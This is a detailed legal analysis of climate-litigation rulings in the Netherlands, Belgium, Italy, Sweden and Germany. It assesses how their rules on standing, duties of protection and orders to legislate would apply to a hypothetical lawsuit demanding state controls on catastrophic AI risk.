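The Netherlands changed its rules on collective actions on 1 January 2020, twelve days after the Supreme Court ruled for Urgenda. An association that brought the test claim in The Hague today would face admissibility checks that Urgenda did not. Greenpeace has since passed those checks in a climate suit for the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands, and won an order requiring the state to put new targets into law. Civil courts in Belgium, Italy and Sweden have reached very different results in similar suits.

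### The Dutch rules since 2020

The new rules come from an act on mass claims known by its Dutch initials, WAMCA. It let organisations claim damages for a whole group of people, and in exchange it tightened the conditions for every collective action, including those that ask for no money. Under the amended Article 3:305a of the Civil Code, an organisation normally has to meet all of these conditions:

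- It is a foundation or an association with full legal capacity, and its articles of association cover the interests it wants to defend.
- It is sufficiently representative, given the people behind it and the size of the claims.
- It has a supervisory body, a way for the people it represents to take part in decisions, a public website with its accounts, and enough money and expertise to run the case.
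- Its directors do not use it to make a profit.
- The case has a close enough link with the Netherlands, for instance because most of the people represented live there.
- It has tried to get what it wants by talking to the defendant first.

If an organisation sues for an idealistic purpose and claims no damages, the court can waive the requirements about supervision, participation, funding, expertise, website and accounts. The organisation must still be representative and non-profit, have a link with the country and have tried to hold talks with the defendant. The court must also find it plausible that one collective action will work better than many separate suits. It can stop a claim that is plainly hopeless.

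The test claim would easily meet most of these requirements. A suit against the Dutch state on behalf of people who live in the Netherlands is clearly linked to the country. The plaintiffs must try to talk to the state before suing, but a written request followed by a two-week wait is enough. Greenpeace waited far longer, sending its warning letter in 2023 and suing in January 2024, according to the litigation database Climate Case Chart.

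#### Why the court admitted Greenpeace

Representativeness is harder to judge, because nobody can count the people who have an interest in a safe climate or in safe AI. In an interim judgment of 25 September 2024, the District Court of The Hague noted that the legislature had left unclear whether and how judges should look for an identifiable group behind an idealistic claim (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2024). It therefore asked whether Greenpeace adequately represented the interests at stake.

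The judges found Greenpeace representative because it had existed for decades, Dutch authorities and courts had often accepted it as a voice for climate interests, and it had no commercial stake in the outcome. They also mentioned the Aarhus Convention. They added that disagreement from many islanders would not by itself have made Greenpeace unrepresentative, and that they had seen no sign of such disagreement. The state did not contest any of this.

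A recently founded association campaigning on AI safety would lack such a record, and the state would have good reason to contest its representativeness. The claimants would be safer if an established organisation led the suit, perhaps a consumer or digital rights group, provided its articles already cover protecting people against dangerous technology. An association that plans to sue in a few years could also start building a membership and a public record now.

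#### Why it excluded the residents

Eight individuals had joined the suit and made the same claims as Greenpeace, but the court declared their claims inadmissible. Under WAMCA, one organisation litigates for everyone whose interests it represents, and the court held that those people can sue alongside it only if they have a direct interest of their own. The eight had not shown one. Their claims concerned everybody with a special tie to Bonaire, and they shared Greenpeace's lawyers.

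The named residents in the test claim would almost certainly be ruled inadmissible too, since they ask for the same thing as the association. They could bring a separate suit with their own lawyer, which, as the court remarked, would preserve their own access to higher courts. But WAMCA gives the collective action priority, so a judge may suspend a separate suit about the same facts for at least a year. Their lawyers would have to consider early whether a resident might later want to complain to the Strasbourg court, because someone who was never a party to the domestic case may have trouble showing that they exhausted domestic remedies.

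Some other parts of WAMCA hardly fit a suit like this. Normally, the judge defines a narrow group of people whom the judgment will bind and lets them opt out. *De Obstakels van de WAMCA voor Ideele Acties* (2024), by the women's rights fund Bureau Clara Wichmann, objected that this is often impossible in idealistic cases. The judges in the Greenpeace case agreed that one can hardly opt out of climate policy and skipped the step. They also skipped the period for settlement talks, which neither side wanted. They decided on admissibility only about eight months after the writ, largely because the state contested so little.

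#### Proposals to tighten the rules

For several years, Dutch politicians have discussed stricter conditions for idealistic suits. In 2023, a majority of the lower house asked the government to explore further requirements on representativeness. The next coalition promised to examine them. The member of parliament Smitskam quoted that promise in *Vragen van het lid Smitskam* (2025) and asked what had come of it. The government commissioned a comparison with other countries and an evaluation of WAMCA, which it sent to parliament in November 2025 with a letter in the series *Rechtsstaat en Rechtsorde* (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

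The parties were still divided in a committee debate in April 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Rechtsstaat en Rechtsorde*, 2026). The previous cabinet had planned extra requirements, which the GroenLinks-PvdA member supported, but with an exception for trade unions. The D66 member thought the research showed no need for new conditions and hoped to close the matter. The Christian Democrat member worried about suits that draw courts into policy, especially those against companies such as Shell. The decision had passed to the new cabinet, and in September the unions FNV and CNV were still writing to the responsible minister (*Evaluatie WAMCA en positie vakbonden*, 2026).

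The law journal article *Staat discrimineert burgers Bonaire bij bescherming tegen klimaatverandering* reports that some people accused Greenpeace of using the islanders to attack climate policy in the European part of the Netherlands. Such criticism of the Bonaire case may encourage a rule requiring proof of broad public support. That rule would hurt an AI association more than it would hurt Greenpeace, which has had decades to find supporters.

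### What the Bonaire judgment decided

Bonaire has about 26,000 inhabitants and lies 90 kilometres off Venezuela. Much of its south is low and flat, and the sea will probably cover significant parts of the island within about twenty-five years. In its final judgment of 28 January 2026, The Hague District Court (2026) found that the state had violated Article 8 ECHR by doing too little both to cut emissions and to prepare the island for climate change. It also found discrimination under Article 14, because the state had protected the islanders later and less systematically than people in Europe.

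The court took its method from the Strasbourg Court's 2024 judgment against Switzerland, the first to apply the ECHR to climate policy as a whole. Judges assess whether a state's measures, taken together, are adequate, so a single shortcoming need not amount to a violation.

#### Article 8 in place of Article 2

Greenpeace had also relied on the right to life under Article 2, but the judges declined to apply it. They accepted that Article 2 could in principle support a collective climate claim, but thought it requires an acute threat to the lives of the group. The expected flooding was very serious, but not "an acute life-threatening situation for the inhabitants of Bonaire in general". Under Article 8, it was enough that the group's life and well-being were at risk in the long term.

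This is a problem for the test claim, which rests on the right to life. The Supreme Court's wording in 2019 suggested that a distant danger to everybody could come under Article 2. If the District Court has read the newer Strasbourg case law correctly, claimants who fear a catastrophe at some unknown date would struggle to show that the threat is acute. They should seek a declaration primarily under Article 8, with Article 2 as a further ground. They could allege the same harm, since Article 8 also covers less immediate dangers to life and health.

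A deeper difficulty for AI plaintiffs is that Greenpeace benefited from rules made for climate cases. The Strasbourg Court has accepted that climate change threatens human rights and that states have long known this. A Dutch climate claimant therefore does not have to prove that weak policy is linked to the known kinds of harm, or that better policy would have a real prospect of reducing that harm. The state has to disprove these points. The Dutch state also argued that judges cannot test compliance with Articles 2 and 8 for a whole group at once, but it lost on that point because the Strasbourg Court allows collective climate complaints.

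AI claimants could not count on any of these concessions and would start from the ordinary rules on positive obligations. As the District Court set them out, these rules require a state to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity according to the level of risk, which fits the test claim rather well. But the claimants must also show that the risk is serious enough and that the state's failure contributes to it, and the state would insist on evidence of both.

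#### Where the standard came from

The state argued that it complied with EU climate law and that the EU had adopted a joint target, but the judges compared Dutch law with the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, and with later decisions of the UN climate conferences. From these they derived a minimum emissions cut of 43 per cent by 2030 compared with 2019. The Dutch Climate Act has ministers "strive" for a 55 per cent cut by 2030, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the Dutch one is measured from 1990 and omits some emissions. The court saw strong signs that both the Dutch and the EU targets were below the UN minimum, and the state failed to show otherwise. The Act also had no binding targets for the years between 2030 and 2050.

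So compliance with EU law was not a complete defence, although it had counted heavily in the air pollution case. The difference may be that Greenpeace could point to a stricter standard that governments, including the Dutch one, had negotiated. Claimants would need a comparable standard against a government that cites the EU's AI Act. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the Netherlands and other countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, was not made under a treaty and sets no minimum standard. The Council of Europe's convention on AI obliges its parties to assess and mitigate risks but does not define what level of risk is too high.

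This part of the judgment is open to criticism even in climate law. In Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt criticise the judges for treating conference decisions almost as if they were treaty provisions. The decision containing the 43 per cent figure only "recognizes" that the world needs a cut of that size. If a higher court agrees with them, AI claimants will find it even harder to base a legal duty on summit declarations.

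The discrimination finding did not depend on an international target. The European Netherlands had had an adaptation strategy since 2016 and Bonaire still had no plan, so the judges could compare how the state treated the two. Once Greenpeace had shown this difference, the state had to justify it and could not. AI claimants have no obvious group to compare themselves with. Residents of Bonaire might try such a comparison, because EU law generally does not extend to the island and the AI Act's protection may not either. But the state could remove that inequality by applying the same rules there, and the court would not have to decide whether the rules were adequate.

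### An order to legislate

The District Court ordered the state to put emission targets into national legislation within 18 months, the same period that the test claim proposes. The targets must be absolute, cover the whole economy, include intermediate steps up to 2050 and comply with the UN agreements. The state must also explain how much the Netherlands may still emit, and ensure by 2030 that a national adaptation plan covering Bonaire meets internationally agreed goals.

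In the Bonaire case, the judges required a law but let the state set the size of the emissions cut, whereas in Urgenda they set the size and let the state decide whether it needed new laws. Requiring a law seems to conflict with the Supreme Court's rule that judges may not order a law with specific content, but the District Court considered it permissible because the state was still free to choose its measures. It refused the orders Greenpeace had sought for particular, much deeper cuts, which would have taken that choice away.

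A government lawyer could fairly answer that the order already sets content by using the terms "absolute", "for the whole economy" and "up to 2050". It is hard to deny that the order goes further into the legislature's work than the Urgenda order did.

The reasons behind the rule still offer some defence. The size of the cuts remains a political decision, and a target in a climate act mainly binds ministers, so it affects people outside the case only once the state has chosen how to meet it.

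The test claim is weaker on this point, because binding controls on frontier AI would apply directly to developers. Claimants following the Bonaire order could instead ask for a law that binds the government. It might require ministers to set a maximum acceptable level of catastrophic risk by a fixed date, give reasons for it and report each year on whether the country is within it. Parliament would choose the level and the rules for companies. This is less than the claimants want, but a Dutch judge could grant it without dictating those rules.

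Plaintiffs should also request weaker orders in case the court refuses the main one. Greenpeace did not get the national carbon budget it wanted, but the court granted its fallback request that the state disclose the emission allowance behind its policy. An AI association could likewise ask the state to publish the risk assessments behind its view that existing rules are enough.

#### The appeal

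In April 2026 the cabinet announced an appeal in a letter to parliament, Rijksoverheid's *Hoger beroep Klimaatzaak Greenpeace Bonaire* (2026). The cabinet objected to the legal framework the judges had used and to the obligations they had drawn from UN conference decisions. Because the District Court had made its orders immediately enforceable, the cabinet also asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the order on targets.

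On 24 November 2026, the Court of Appeal largely refused the state's request to pause the Bonaire ruling. The state must still have targets in law by 28 July 2027, although it may leave out international aviation and shipping (Gore-Langton, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, 2026). According to *Hof* (Dagblad010, 2026), the District Court should not have included those emissions in its order because Greenpeace had never made a claim about them. A Dutch civil judge cannot give claimants more than they request. On 4 December, the government wrote to parliament about the ruling and the next steps in the appeal, in a letter published by the monitoring site 1848.nl (*Klimaatzaak Bonaire*, 2026). The appeal is therefore still pending, and the Court of Appeal could still overturn the order to legislate.

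Even an enforceable order does not guarantee that the state will act. Quell (2026), in *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*, reported that the broadcaster NOS had found the government taking no measures to carry out the judgment six months after the ruling. De Jong and van Asselt recall that the state also made little effort to comply with the first Urgenda order, and that the pandemic and low gas prices later helped it meet the target. They also see a problem with an order that leaves open the size of the emissions cut. If the new targets are too weak, Greenpeace can go back to court, but the judge who supervises compliance cannot impose a particular cut, because the District Court has already rejected that claim.

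### Belgium: from a declaration to an order

The Belgian association Klimaatzaak ("climate case") sued in 2015, the year of the first Urgenda judgment, and more than 58,000 people joined as claimants. Belgium divides climate policy among the federal state and the Flemish, Walloon and Brussels regions, so the association had to sue all four governments. A dispute over whether to conduct the case in French or Dutch took about three years.

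On 17 June 2021, the French-speaking Court of First Instance in Brussels found that all four defendants had breached their duty of care under the Civil Code and violated Articles 2 and 8 ECHR. It accepted the individuals as claimants along with the association because each of them faced personal harm, even though other Belgians faced the same harm. This approach is more generous than the Dutch one, and the same reasoning could allow the residents in the test claim to take part.

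But the court issued only a declaration. Klimaatzaak wanted it to order specific cuts, and the judges held that the size and pace of reductions were for the legislature and the executive to decide. They found no binding rule that set the figure the claimants wanted.

The Brussels Court of Appeal took a different view on 30 November 2023 and ordered the federal state, Flanders and Brussels to do their part in cutting emissions from Belgian territory by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. It reasoned that a judge may order a public authority to stop acting unlawfully, as long as the judge does not choose the means. The claimants had asked for a deeper cut, but the court considered that ordering one would exceed its powers. It found no breach by Wallonia, and it postponed a decision on financial penalties until it had later emissions figures. Flanders took the case to the Court of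 Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, which reviews only questions of law. Such an appeal does not normally suspend a civil judgment.

The appeal judges had a minimum figure to rely on, which probably explains much of the change between the two Belgian rulings. The EU wrote its 55 per cent target into law two weeks after the first judgment, so the appeal judges could present that percentage as a floor that politicians had already accepted, much as the Dutch courts had used the bottom of the range in Urgenda. The figure cannot be the whole explanation, because the two courts also disagreed about how far an order may go.

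Belgium's rule on standing is useful for an AI claim. Since 2018, Article 17 of the Judicial Code has let an association sue to protect human rights if it defends a collective interest and has a specific purpose of its own that it pursues actively and over time. The rule extends beyond the environment, so the lack of an AI equivalent to the Aarhus Convention matters less than elsewhere. The association would have to work out which Belgian government is responsible for which controls, since a region without the relevant powers could escape liability. It might then win a declaration if the judges accept that the danger is real. Its request for an order would face the 2021 objection, because the claimants could not name a minimum level of control that Belgium or the EU had accepted and then failed to meet.

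### Italy: no jurisdiction over the state's policy

In June 2021, the environmental association A Sud and more than 200 other claimants sued the Italian state in the civil court of Rome. They called the case Giudizio Universale, "the Last Judgment", and asked for a 92 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030. They relied on both human rights and the general rule of tort in the Civil Code.

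In early 2024, the Rome tribunal declined to hear the claim because of what Italian law calls an absolute lack of jurisdiction, meaning that no court could decide it. The tribunal held that parliament and government were responsible for deciding how the state tackles climate change, and that a civil judge who reviewed those choices under tort law would breach the separation of powers. It added that the claimants should have taken any objection to the national energy and climate plan to the administrative courts. It did not decide whether Italy was doing enough.

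The same court would probably treat the test claim the same way. More claimants or better evidence would make no difference, because the obstacle was what the claimants asked the court to do. A civil judge who may not review the adequacy of climate policy is unlikely to review that of AI policy, which has fewer legal targets.

In July 2025, Italy's Court of Cassation allowed a climate suit against the energy company Eni to proceed. Greenpeace Italy, the campaign group ReCommon and twelve citizens had sued Eni and two public shareholders, the finance ministry and the state investment bank Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. They wanted Eni to cut its emissions and the shareholders to adopt a climate policy for their stake. The defendants argued that the case, like Giudizio Universale, was a political matter outside the courts' jurisdiction. The court's joint chambers, which settle disputes over jurisdiction,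 disagreed because the claimants alleged that a company's conduct had harmed them, which is an ordinary question of civil liability. They left the trial judge to decide whether climate law imposed duties on Eni. They also held that Italian courts could consider emissions by Eni's foreign subsidiaries, because the claimants said they suffered the harm in Italy.

The defendant's role therefore decided each case, because the finance ministry could be sued as a shareholder but the state could not be sued as a policymaker. Plaintiffs worried about AI could use the ruling against a developer or a company that deploys a dangerous system in Italy, and they could argue that Italian courts have jurisdiction over a foreign firm because the threatened harm would occur in Italy. But such a suit would not centre on the state's positive obligations and could not lead to general controls. Plaintiffs could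 sue the state as a shareholder only if it held a stake in a company that develops such systems.

The tribunal's remark about the administrative courts may be more useful to a plaintiff who insists on suing the state. Italy passed a general law on AI in September 2025 that requires the government to renew a national AI strategy regularly. An association could challenge that strategy, or the government's failure to update it, before an administrative judge. It would have to show that the strategy was unlawful, for example because it ignored a risk that the law required the government to consider. The remedy would be a new strategy, which might contain no binding controls.

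### Sweden: the wrong claimants and the wrong request

About 600 young people, organised as Aurora, brought a group action against the Swedish state in November 2022. One of them, Anton Foley, sued on behalf of the rest. They asked the courts to find that Sweden was violating their rights under the ECHR and to order it to do its fair share against climate change. The ECHR has been a statute in Sweden since 1995, so judges there can apply it. The Nacka district court asked the Supreme Court whether it could hear such a case.

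The Supreme Court ruled on 19 February 2025 that it could not hear the claim as Aurora had framed it. Parliament and the government decide independently which climate measures Sweden takes, and a court may not order them to take any particular one. The individuals also failed to meet the very strict test that the Strasbourg Court applies to individuals who bring climate complaints. Suing as a group of hundreds did not change this, because none of the members had shown a sufficiently personal threat.

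The judges said an association that meets certain conditions may have the right to bring a climate case, even though its members could not. They did not decide whether such a case would succeed.

Of the four countries, Sweden would require the most changes to the test claim. The named residents would have to withdraw unless one of them faced an unusually direct danger. The request for controls within 18 months would also have to be dropped, leaving an association asking for a declaration. Even then, the state could argue that associations' right to sue comes from Strasbourg's climate case law and applies only to climate cases.

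The association's best answer is to cite the Strasbourg Court's reasons for hearing associations. The Hague District Court summarised them as follows: when people face particularly complex decisions by public authorities, a collective body may be their only effective way to defend their interests. Strasbourg had made this point before it heard any climate case, and it applies to AI policy at least as well as to climate policy. But the District Court also noted that Strasbourg does not otherwise allow collective complaints, so a Swedish judge who admitted an AI association would have to go beyond existing case law.

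## Germany: the constitutional complaint in Neubauer

In Germany, the residents in the test claim have a fair chance of standing before the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), but the association has almost none. Swedish judges, by contrast, might hear an association over state inaction but not its members. The residents would file a constitutional complaint, as a group of mostly young people did against Germany's climate statute. The Court ruled on that case, known as Neubauer after the activist Luisa Neubauer, on 24 March 2021.

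German claimants have two advantages over Dutch ones: Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects life and physical integrity, and the Federal Constitutional Court can review Acts of Parliament against it. Claimants therefore don't need to rely on the ECHR, which in the Court's view gives no wider protection against environmental dangers than Article 2(2) does.

### From filing to decision

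The constitutional complaint is based on Article 94(1) no. 4a of the Basic Law. Neubauer and other older rulings cite Article 93(1) no. 4a, because the provision moved when parliament rewrote both articles. The amendment did not change who may complain. The Bundestag, the lower house, adopted it on 19 December 2024. According to *Bundesverfassungsgericht gestärkt* (Eichwede, 2024), a statement for the Social Democrats, the amendment was meant to protect the Court against authoritarian attacks.

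Under section 90 of the Federal Constitutional Court Act, anyone who holds fundamental rights may file a constitutional complaint about any act of public authority. *Entscheidung des Monats* (2021), Alpmann Schmidt's case note for law students, uses Neubauer to explain that this includes statutes. Filing is free and does not require a lawyer. But under sections 23 and 92, the complainant must give proper reasons, setting out which act or omission may have violated which right, and how. Several arguments in Neubauer failed solely because they did not meet this requirement.

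A chamber of three justices then screens the complaint. Under section 93a, the Court has to accept it only if it raises a constitutional question of fundamental importance or if the complainant's rights cannot otherwise be enforced. The chamber can refuse the complaint by unanimous vote without giving reasons, and the complainant cannot appeal. Complaints that raise new questions of principle go to one of the Court's two senates, each with eight justices. The Court receives several thousand complaints a year, and about 2 per cent have succeeded since it opened in 1951.

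Neubauer consisted of four complaints brought before the First Senate by 45 individuals and two environmental associations. They challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019, which required Germany to cut emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 and set annual emission amounts for each sector until then. The Bundestag and the federal government argued that the complaints were inadmissible.

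### Personally, presently and directly affected

At this stage, complainants need only show that the state may have violated one of their own fundamental rights. They must also show that the challenged act affects them personally, presently and directly.

The Court has long held that Article 2(2) also obliges the state to protect people's lives against others. It calls this positive obligation a duty of protection. A state that breaches the duty violates the right of each person it failed to protect, so each of them can file a complaint. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), Article 2(2) covers environmental harm "regardless of who or what circumstances are the cause". The duty also covers future harm, so it applies even if nobody has been hurt yet. Residents who fear an AI system built by a private company could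 rely on the same right, but they would have to extend reasoning about pollution to a different kind of danger.

The Bundestag objected that some of the complainants were no worse off than countless other people in hot or low-lying places. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that a danger can affect people individually even when very many others share it. German law forbids the *actio popularis*, a suit to defend the public interest by someone whose own rights are not at stake. But these complainants were defending their own health and property, and they did not have to show that the danger set them apart from everybody else. The Court contrasted this with the case law of the EU's courts, which expect applicants to show such a difference.

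This is the most useful part of the order for an AI claim. The residents in the test claim could meet the requirement even if they admitted that they face the same danger as all of Germany's roughly 80 million people. Calliess (2021) wrote in *Das „Klimaurteil“ des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* that the Court had overcome its restrictive earlier case law on access.

The complainants had a harder time showing that a danger decades away affects people now. The Court noted that global warming is largely irreversible and that the complainants might live to see it damage their health and homes. It cited its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, under which a statute can conflict with the Basic Law even if the serious risks arise only later, when others apply it. This applies especially where nobody can correct what happens once it has begun.

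AI claimants would need to identify something equally hard to undo. One candidate is publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The state would answer that every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, whereas most model releases have not led to disaster.

A statute affects people directly if it interferes with their rights without any further legal act. The complainants met this condition for the emission amounts up to 2030. On protection of life, they did not meet it for a clause that only allowed the government to set later amounts by ordinance, since they could challenge the ordinance once it existed. In a passage that the abridged English version leaves out, the Bundesverfassungsgericht added that they did not have to find and challenge each decision that causes emissions. Parliament had chosen to regulate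 total emissions in one framework act and had to answer for that act as a whole. By the same logic, AI claimants could challenge a general statute without waiting for the release of a particular model.

### Article 20a, associations and people abroad

Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, including for future generations. The Court held that this includes climate action and that judges can enforce it. But no one can base a constitutional complaint on Article 20a alone, because it sets an objective for the state and grants no individual right. It is outside the Basic Law's section on fundamental rights, and the article on constitutional complaints does not list it. Parliament had discussed an individual right to environmental protection several times and decided against one in the 1994 constitutional reform.

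The complainants still benefited from Article 20a. Once their complaint was admissible on other grounds, the Court could consider whether the restrictions they faced were compatible with that article. Article 20a also provided the measurable standard, because parliament had given it specific content by adopting the Paris Agreement's temperature limits. People who sue over AI have no such article to rely on. They also cannot bring claims on behalf of people not yet born, who according to the Court have no fundamental rights of their own, even though the state owes them a general duty of protection.

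The two associations called themselves "advocates of nature" and argued that parliament had breached EU climate law. The Court dismissed their complaint because neither the Basic Law nor the rules of procedure let an association complain on nature's behalf. It conceded that Article 20a would obviously have more effect if such complaints were possible, but parliament had not changed the constitution to allow them. The associations also claimed that climate policy would restrict their own freedom. The Court found that they had mentioned their property and professional activity only in the abstract and had not explained what losses they expected.

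An association concerned with AI risk would also lack standing, because the right to life protects only natural persons. It could still find suitable residents to sign the complaint and pay for their lawyers and experts. A fairly large organisation could afford the costs, and in Neubauer the Court ordered the state to repay half of the successful complainants' expenses.

Fifteen of the 45 individual complainants lived in Bangladesh and Nepal. The Court admitted their complaint about the duty of protection because it could not rule out from the start that the Basic Law obliges Germany to protect people abroad from climate change. Article 1(3) binds German authorities to fundamental rights without mentioning a territorial limit, and German emissions contribute a little to the harm those people suffer. The Court left open whether the duty exists. If it does, it demands less than the duty owed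 to people in Germany, because Germany cannot build dykes or move settlements in another country. The Court found no breach in any case, since Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed laws to carry it out. People living abroad could therefore join an AI complaint, but they would probably add little to its chances. They would need a connection with Germany similar to the emissions, such as a company operating a dangerous system from there.

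### Other courts first, and the one-year limit

Section 90(2) requires complainants to exhaust other remedies first. The Neubauer complainants met this requirement easily because German law offers no ordinary remedy aimed directly at an Act of Parliament. Their complaints could address the federal government only as a participant in lawmaking. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, anyone who wants ministers to take separate action must first go to the administrative courts. The residents in the test claim should therefore demand a statute from parliament and leave out any request for ministerial action, such as negotiating a treaty.

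The related principle of subsidiarity also requires complainants to try every reasonable means of correcting the violation, even indirect ones, so that other courts can first clarify the facts and the ordinary law. The Court excused the complainants in Neubauer from this because a suit for a declaration in the administrative courts was probably not open to them and would not have revealed new facts. The Court could take the science from the IPCC's reports and the work of official German advisers.

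Subsidiarity may be an obstacle for an AI complaint, because the facts about catastrophic risk are in dispute and no body has the standing on AI that the IPCC has on climate. If the claimants could plausibly have sued in an administrative court, the government would argue that they should have gone there first to have the evidence examined. The claimants could answer that subsidiarity requires only reasonable steps, and that no administrative court can order parliament to pass a law. The complaint should address subsidiarity expressly.

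Section 93(3) gives complainants one year after a statute enters into force to challenge it. The Climate Change Act took effect in December 2019, and three of the four complaints followed in early 2020. The fourth dated from 2018, before the act existed, so the complainants could challenge only parliament's failure to act.

### Complaining about a gap or about a statute

Under German law, people can in principle complain about a legislative omission as such only if the legislature has been completely inactive. If it has passed a statute, even a very weak one, they must normally attack the statute and argue that it does not meet the duty of protection. The Bundesverfassungsgericht applied this rule to the 2018 complaint. After parliament passed the Climate Change Act, the complainants tried to keep their original objection to legislative inaction alongside a new attack on the act, but the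 court declared the original objection inadmissible.

The Court qualified this rule, so that an existing statute blocks a complaint about an omission only within the field the statute is supposed to cover. A law on customer-service chatbots, for instance, would not block a complaint that parliament had ignored AI-designed pathogens.

The difference also affects timing. The one-year limit applies to complaints against statutes, while people can complain about an omission for as long as it lasts. If parliament passes a weak law, opponents therefore have one year to challenge it, and those who miss the deadline may have to wait until parliament amends the relevant provisions.

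### How much discretion parliament has

The complainants' central argument, that the state was not protecting their lives, was admissible but failed. The Court reviews duties of protection only to a limited extent, because they leave the choice of means to parliament. It finds a breach if parliament

- has taken no precautions at all,
- has adopted measures that are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the required protection, or
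- has fallen significantly short of that protection.

The Federal Constitutional Court said, for example, that a climate strategy that did not aim for climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, because warming stops only when net emissions reach zero. It also said that letting climate change continue unchecked and only adapting to it would be completely inadequate. The Climate Change Act had neither fault.

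The complainants came closest to succeeding on the last test, but the Court's answers show how generous that test is to the state. They wanted a limit of 1.5°C. The Court replied that scientists can compare the consequences of 1.5°C and 2°C but cannot say how much warming a country should accept. Even if the cut of 55 per cent was designed for 2°C, the Court reasoned, Germany could perhaps adapt to the remaining health risks. Two studies for government bodies predicted that existing measures would cut emissions by only about 51 or 52 per cent, but the Court considered that the state still had time to make up the difference.

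A government that has an AI law, a regulator and a stated aim would probably pass this test too, even if experts thought its policy too weak. The claimants would need to show that the approach cannot work, as the Court said of a climate policy that did not aim for neutrality. For example, they might argue that checks that begin only when a company puts a model on the market cannot prevent an accident during its development. This argument is better than a general complaint that the rules are too lax, because stricter enforcement would not fix the flaw.

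Two other passages would help plaintiffs. The Court held that the state has a duty of protection even though Germany cannot stop climate change alone, and that the duty then includes seeking international solutions. The Court also accepted that fundamental rights require the state to prevent environmental destruction "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions", a phrase from its 2010 order on the CERN particle collider, but it saw no breach because parliament had taken some action.

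The complaint succeeded in part on another ground. The act allowed such high emissions until 2030 that people would later face disproportionate restrictions on almost every freedom, and it did too little to plan the cuts after that year. Most of the complainants had hardly argued this, but once a complaint is admissible, the Court examines every fundamental right that its subject may affect. Jahn (2022) agreed with the result but criticised the legal reasoning.

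The Constitutional Court found the provisions incompatible with fundamental rights and ordered parliament to enact, by the end of 2022, rules for the period from 2031. The provisions stayed in force in the meantime. Parliament had about 21 months, slightly longer than the test claim allows, but passed a stricter act within a few months. The court does not need the careful distinctions that Dutch courts use to justify an order to legislate, because reviewing parliament's work is its job. It still leaves the content of the rules to parliament as far as possible.

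### The triage order of December 2021

Nine months after Neubauer, the Court upheld a complaint about a pure omission. During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors faced a possible shortage of intensive care beds, and there was no statute on how to choose which patients to treat. Nine people with disabilities or pre-existing conditions feared that doctors would rank them last because of their lower chances of survival. In June 2020, they complained that the lack of rules exposed them to discrimination, as Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions* (2022) recounts.

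The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) found that parliament had violated Article 3(3) of the Basic Law, which forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The article also gives the state a general mandate to protect disabled people against discrimination by others. According to the headnotes in *BVerfG verpflichtet Gesetzgeber zur Regelung der Triage* (2022), this mandate can become a concrete duty where people are especially vulnerable. The Court found that the complainants were in such a situation because they could die as a result of discrimination. Euronews (2021) reported that parliament had to act "without delay", but the Court did not tell it what the rules should be.

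The order shows that a complaint about a legislative omission can succeed before anyone has died, but it is only of limited help to AI claimants. The complainants belonged to a group that the Basic Law specifically protects, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people indiscriminately. They could also describe exactly when the danger would arise, which was when a doctor had one bed and two patients. And because parliament had passed nothing on the subject, the Court did not have to judge whether existing rules were good enough.

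Parliament enacted triage rules in 2022. Doctors then filed their own constitutional complaints, and in 2025 the Court struck the rules down because the federation lacked the power to make them. Companies that develop AI could challenge an AI statute by the same route, relying on their freedom to carry on a business, so the Court might annul a law that the residents had won.

### The missing state climate laws

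After Neubauer, mostly young complainants challenged climate policy in ten of the sixteen German states. In six states, they complained that the state parliament had not legislated to limit emissions, and in the other four they challenged existing statutes. On 18 January 2022, a chamber of the Bundesverfassungsgericht unanimously refused all eleven complaints because they had no prospect of success.

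The complainants relied chiefly on the future-freedom argument. The three justices held that it works only if the legislature being challenged is bound by a total emissions budget that a court can at least roughly determine. Under such a budget, every tonne allowed today legally requires a cut later. Germany as a whole had one, but neither the Basic Law nor federal statutes divided it among the states. A complaint must also normally challenge the total emissions that the law allows, since a single measure or gap would rarely shift the whole burden into the future.

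This probably rules out the future-freedom argument for AI claimants as well. No law sets a total amount of risk that today's AI releases use up, though claimants might argue, perhaps correctly, that lax rules now will force the state to impose drastic controls after a disaster, such as software bans or mass surveillance of computer use.

The chamber rejected the duty-of-protection argument in a few lines. The federal statute already protected the complainants sufficiently, and the chamber did not see how the absence of a state law could change that. It considered the combined protection from all levels of government, not whether each parliament had acted. A federal government defending its AI policy could similarly argue that the European Union has already legislated.

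No later climate complaint has succeeded. In December 2022 a chamber refused one about the lack of a general speed limit on German motorways, because the complainants had not shown how the lack of a limit would lead to harsh restrictions later. Parliament weakened the Climate Change Act in 2024, and new complaints followed. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, Greenpeace and the environmental group Germanwatch launched one with 55,000 citizens, including Luisa Neubauer. Complaints against the amended act were still pending in June 2025, when the law firm Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2025) sent the Court further arguments about a new expert report and a constitutional amendment that mentions climate neutrality. A ruling could show whether the Court still turns associations away now that the Strasbourg Court hears them in climate cases.

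### Which AI statute, by whom and by what date

Unlike South Korea, which has a national AI act that complainants can challenge, Germany has left the main rules to the EU's AI Act, which applies directly, and has passed a statute to implement it, the KI-MIG. The Bundestag adopted the statute on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, consented on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). It entered into force on 29 July. Germany was late, since member states had to name their supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the Bundesrat (2026) papers on the bill.

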